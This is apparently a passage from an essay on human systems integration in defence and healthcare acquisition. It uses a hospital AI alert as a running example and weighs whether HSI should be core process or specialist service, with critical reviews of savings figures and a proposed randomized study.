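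The stages are clear and easy to enforce, but a count of patients is a weak test of safety. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A 0.6% error rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for a potentially fatal drug.

The hospital could plan similar stages for its alert. After the silent run, the software would advise nurses on one ward, and then on all of them. Later it might page the doctor directly when a score is above 90, with a copy to the nurse, who could cancel the page. The hospital could take that last step only if, for example, reviewers judged at least 285 of 300 alerts above 90 to be right. If the supplier then replaced the model, the software would go back to advising nurses until the new version had passed the same test, because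 the 300 alerts came from the old one.

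## Is human systems integration a core process or a specialist service?

The team that builds the hospital's alert needs nurses to interview, a simulated ward and a new test when the model changes. Someone has to pay for these, and someone needs the power to delay the launch if nurses keep missing the second alert. If HSI is a core process, the people who run the project do this work as part of their job, from the first requirement onwards. If it is a specialist service, they call in experts when they want advice and decide how much of it to follow.

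The Pentagon treats HSI as both a core process and a specialist service. The Department of Defense defines it as a "systems engineering process and program management effort", which makes it core work. But the office that leads on HSI policy is called Specialty Engineering. *Evolving Role of the Human for Digital Engineering Transformation*, by the office's director (DeLuca, 2024), lists HSI among the office's subjects, alongside reliability, manufacturing, system safety and value engineering.

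### Why it might belong at the core

The main argument is that early choices settle most of what HSI could change, which is also the reasoning behind NASA's cost curve. By the critical design review, the later of a project's two main design reviews, NASA sees almost no chance left to change the system's lifetime costs. *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success* (Algarín, 2016) cites research on weapons programmes in which fixing a mistake made by the time full development started cost three to ten times as much as the original work.

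In the hospital, sending each alert to the patient's own nurse affects how many nurses the ward needs at night, what they have to learn, and how often a second alert goes unanswered. An expert who arrives after the hospital has signed the contract and set the rota can improve little more than the wording of the alerts on the phone.

This argument is weaker for some parts of an AI system than for an aircraft. The hospital can change the alert's threshold in an afternoon, whereas moving an access panel on a finished helicopter takes far more work. But staffing, training and contracts are still slow and expensive to change.

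Another argument is that someone has to make trade-offs between HSI's domains. NASA gives the example of an easier-to-use screen that costs more to build but saves money on training. An expert responsible only for screens can't move money from the training budget to cover the extra cost.

Schwartz and colleagues warn in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference for the profession, that handing HSI to a "specialty engineering" team leaves the person in charge of it without enough scope or authority. They also think it can be a mistake to give that job to a human factors engineer who doesn't know systems engineering well. This is professional advice, and they offer no data on how projects turned out under each arrangement.

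### Why it might be a specialist service

There may not be enough HSI experts for every project to have one. DeLuca complains that some people who claim to be HSI experts lack proper training. DVIDS's *Rebuilding the Army Acquisition Workforce for Speed, Agility and Results* reports that the US Army has cut its acquisition workforce by 10%, which left some areas critically short of talent, but it doesn't specify whether HSI was one of them. If a health service had 40 AI projects and five specialists, an equal share would give each project about five hours a week. The service would probably do better to assign the specialists to the few projects that could hurt patients.

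Projects also need different amounts of HSI. Software that plans canteen menus doesn't need to be tested in a simulated night shift, and when every project must follow the full process, teams easily start treating it as paperwork.

Finally, a project needs one person who is responsible for the whole design. If an HSI lead could overrule the chief engineer on staffing, and a software lead could overrule both on the model, nobody would be responsible for how the nurse and the alert perform together. It also helps to have experts who don't depend on the project for their jobs, because they can more easily report that a design is failing. NASA has "technical authorities" for this purpose and funds them separately from the projects they check.

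The two positions are closer than they look. In Schwartz and colleagues' account, the person in charge of HSI is a senior engineer who reports to the chief engineer or the lead systems engineer, adjusts the effort to the project, and brings in experts from each domain. This keeps responsibility clear and uses scarce experts sparingly. The two sides still disagree about whether this person should help set the project's budget, requirements and contract. The case for a core process seems stronger here, because a hospital can hire an expert at any point in the project but can't easily rewrite a signed contract.

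### Where the savings figures come from

Official guides suggest that early HSI pays for itself many times over, and the dispute would matter less if this were clear. NASA reports that HSI typically costs 2% to 4.2% of the price of acquiring a system and returns 40 to 60 times the investment. Taken literally, these figures mean that HSI on a $1 billion system would save between $800 million and $2.5 billion. NASA took them from a 2009 Air Force handbook. NASA also states that attention to HSI's domains at the start can save upward of 40% to 65% of project funding later, but gives no source for this. The Department of Defense calls the payoff "enormous" but gives no figure, and it cites NASA's handbook among its sources for HSI's benefits.

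NASA concedes that few case studies fully evaluate HSI's return on investment, because hardly anyone can compare a programme that used HSI with an identical one that didn't. In 2024, DeLuca listed the lack of measures of this return as a problem, both for single programmes and for the whole department.

Older figures are easier to check. Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, calculated the returns for three Army systems:

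| System | Cost | Estimated savings | Ratio | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $74.9 million | $3.29 billion | 43.9 to 1 | 20 years |
| Apache Longbow helicopter | $12.3 million | $268.8 million | 21.8 to 1 | 20 years |
| Fox reconnaissance vehicle | $60,000 | $2–4 million | 33 to 1 | 1 year |

The Comanche was still in development, so its savings were projections, measured against the older helicopters it was meant to replace. About four fifths of the projected savings came from needing fewer people. A new helicopter designed without HSI might have saved some of that money too, because it would have had newer parts. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before it entered service, so nobody could check the projections against real costs.

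For the Apache, the manufacturer estimated that five of 80 design fixes saved $16.8 million. Booher multiplied this by 16 to cover all 80. But his summary describes the five as "high payoff", and their savings ranged from $76,000 to more than $10 million each, so the other 75 probably saved less on average. If only the five fixes are counted against the whole cost of the HSI team, the ratio of savings to cost falls to about 5 to 1. That would still be an excellent return, although the largest saving depends on a guess about avoided accidents.

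The Fox, a vehicle that detects chemical, biological and nuclear contamination, is the most believable case because the savings were small and came within a year. The Army wanted to reduce its crew from four to three, but the new version failed its first operational assessment and the programme was close to being cancelled. Specialists from the Army Research Laboratory used computer models to combine two crew positions into one and check the workload. The models predicted that a mission would take 22 minutes less. Most of the money was saved by avoiding a longer test. The case counts slightly against the core-process view, since the programme called in the specialists only when it was in trouble.

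Booher also argued that the Comanche program would have spent nearly as much on HSI's domains if it had funded each one separately, and that the benefits came from integrating them. Supporters of a core process need to show this, but he had no comparable program that funded the domains separately.

Algarín compared 16 large weapons programmes by counting words related to HSI in 546 documents and testing whether the counts predicted delays, overspending or poor performance, using six measures. Four of the six statistical models showed some relationship. In three of them, more words about manpower, personnel and training went with fewer delays or cost overruns, but in the fourth they went with more overruns. The relationships were also weak, and the model for delays correctly identified only five of the 146 documents associated with a delay. The words counted included "manager" and "operational",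 which a programme could use often without consulting users.

### Ten defence software programmes

*User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026), a newer comparison, looks at what programmes did instead of the words they used. It scored ten US defence software programmes, most of them the Army's, on five equally weighted dimensions. Four covered how the Pentagon bought the software and how the contractor built it. The fifth covered results, such as whether soldiers found the software usable and adopted it willingly.

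Programmes seldom publish how much they involved users, so Ratanaphruks inferred it from public records. The signs included the type of contract, any mention of HSI in it, reports of sessions with users, and designers working inside the development team. Evidence on results came from official test reports, government audits and the press.

The three highest-scoring programmes were TITAN, an Army ground station for intelligence; the Army's headset programme; and KRADOS, which the Air Force uses to plan air operations. All three used newer, faster ways of buying and hired either young defence technology firms or a mix of old and new contractors. Programmes that began before the 2020s generally scored lower. One was DCGS-A, an Army intelligence system so frustrating that its users preferred commercial software, though it improved after the Army changed its development methods and supplier. Among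 the ten programmes, those with higher scores on the first four dimensions tended to have better results.

One exception was AFATDS, which directs artillery fire. Its contractors were more traditional, but it still scored well on both development practice and results. Human factors specialists had worked on it, and soldiers had given regular feedback. Traditional contractors can evidently do this work if the programme requires it.

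Ratanaphruks presents these patterns as associations, not causes, for good reasons. Part of the pattern is built into the score, which treats a fast buying route as a sign of user involvement. Testers have also had more years to find faults in older programmes. The headset would probably have scored lower before a new company, Anduril, took it over, and DeLuca used a 2022 headline about it as a warning of what happens without HSI. A capable contractor may also both consult users and write better software, without the first causing the second. Ten programmes are too few to separate these explanations.

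### Why policy doesn't reach the people writing the software

The Pentagon has required HSI for years, yet programmes still produce software that is hard to use. Ratanaphruks also gives three likely reasons for this, drawn from earlier writing and not tested on the ten programmes.

The first is contracts. If a call for bids doesn't mention HSI, a company that includes it will look more expensive than one that leaves it out. A hospital that asks only for an accurate alert will tend to hire the supplier that hasn't budgeted for a simulated ward with 80 nurses.

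Timing is another reason. Some programmes consult users only around major reviews, which can be far apart, while developers change the software every few weeks. By the time users complain about a part of the software, the team may have built a lot more on top of it.

The last reason is how companies are organised. Traditional defence contractors usually place human factors engineers in a safety or systems department, where they check that a design complies with the rules, whereas designers in commercial software companies work beside the programmers every day. This agrees with the SEBoK's warning, but contracts add a further problem. Even if the buyer treats HSI as core work, the supplier has little reason to do it unless the contract pays for it.

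### Does it slow projects down?

Interviews and tests take time, and a commander who needs software this month may reasonably prefer an awkward tool to none. The Army addresses this with a method called Soldier-Centered Agile, which it used on AFATDS. Soldiers try the software during each short development cycle, and their feedback shapes the next one. For the hospital's alert, four nurses could spend two hours with the latest version every three weeks. Over 24 weeks, this would take 64 hours of nurses' time, and the programmers could keep working throughout.

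Ratanaphruks doesn't report whether the method made delivery faster or slower. The Fox is some evidence that HSI can save time, since the models let the Army make do with a test of two or three weeks. But short sessions with a few users can't replace every test. They would quickly show that nurses can't press a button while wearing gloves, but not that nurses have become slightly worse at spotting the patients the software misses. Detecting that takes hundreds of cases, so a hospital that wants to know before the launch will have to wait.

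The Pentagon's 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* keeps the usual balance between cost, schedule and performance but gives more weight to speed, according to Federal News Network's *Department of Defense acquisition reform* (2026). In January 2026 the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, replaced its process for approving requirements, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Congress changed less than expected in its 2026 defence act, according to a lawyer in Federal News Network's *The 2026 NDAA reshaped acquisition. Here's a peek at 2027 reforms* (2026), partly because the department had already made many of the changes itself.

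These reforms could help HSI. Ratanaphruks argues that shorter cycles suit user feedback better than the old reviews did. New "portfolio acquisition executives" control requirements, contracts, testing and funding for a group of programmes, so one executive could order user tests for the whole group, but could just as easily cut them to meet a deadline. The Air Force secretary wants programmes to build "minimum viable products" rather than perfect ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink Offers Update on Air Force's Acquisition Reform* (2026). This is compatible with HSI only if a product must work when its users operate it to count as viable.

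In The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon Built a Faster Engine, Nobody Built the Steering*, a former head of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force objects that the reforms speed up development and deployment but make nobody responsible for measuring whether the equipment works once troops have it. This is one person's opinion, but the gap would be serious for AI, which the Department of Defense has been pushing to adopt faster since January 2026. If a programme installed a new model every month but tested with users only once a year, eleven of the twelve versions would be deployed without user testing. HSI guidance has also lagged. In 2022 the department promised advice for each of its acquisition pathways in later editions of its guidebook, and in 2024 DeLuca still listed a second edition as future work.

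The objection about speed is therefore reasonable when HSI consists of documents and rare reviews, but much weaker when it consists of regular sessions with users, which take little time and can prevent a long repair.

### A study that could settle it

To find out whether early HSI is worthwhile for AI systems, researchers would need many similar projects, such as AI tools that a national health service is buying for its hospitals, and would randomly assign each to one of three groups. In the first group, an HSI lead with 3% of the project's budget would join before anyone wrote the requirements, help write the contract, and be able to delay the launch until the tool passed a test with users. Projects in the second group would have the same share of their budget to spend on specialists whenever they chose. The third group would have no money set aside for HSI.

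Two years after each launch, the researchers would compare delivery dates, total costs (including staff time and retraining), and the errors that staff and software made together. Assessors would count the errors without knowing which group a project belonged to. Comparing the first two groups would show whether early authority matters when spending is equal, and comparing them with the third would show whether the money was worth spending.

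If the costs of similar projects typically vary by about 40% around their average, the study would need about 63 projects in each group to detect a saving of 20%. A large health service might start 189 small AI projects over several years, but no air force will start that many helicopter projects. Staff who moved between projects would also take good habits with them, which would make early HSI look less valuable than it is. Armed forces could at least record each programme's user tests and Human Readiness Level from the start, before anyone knows the outcome, and later compare them with the programme's costs and errors.
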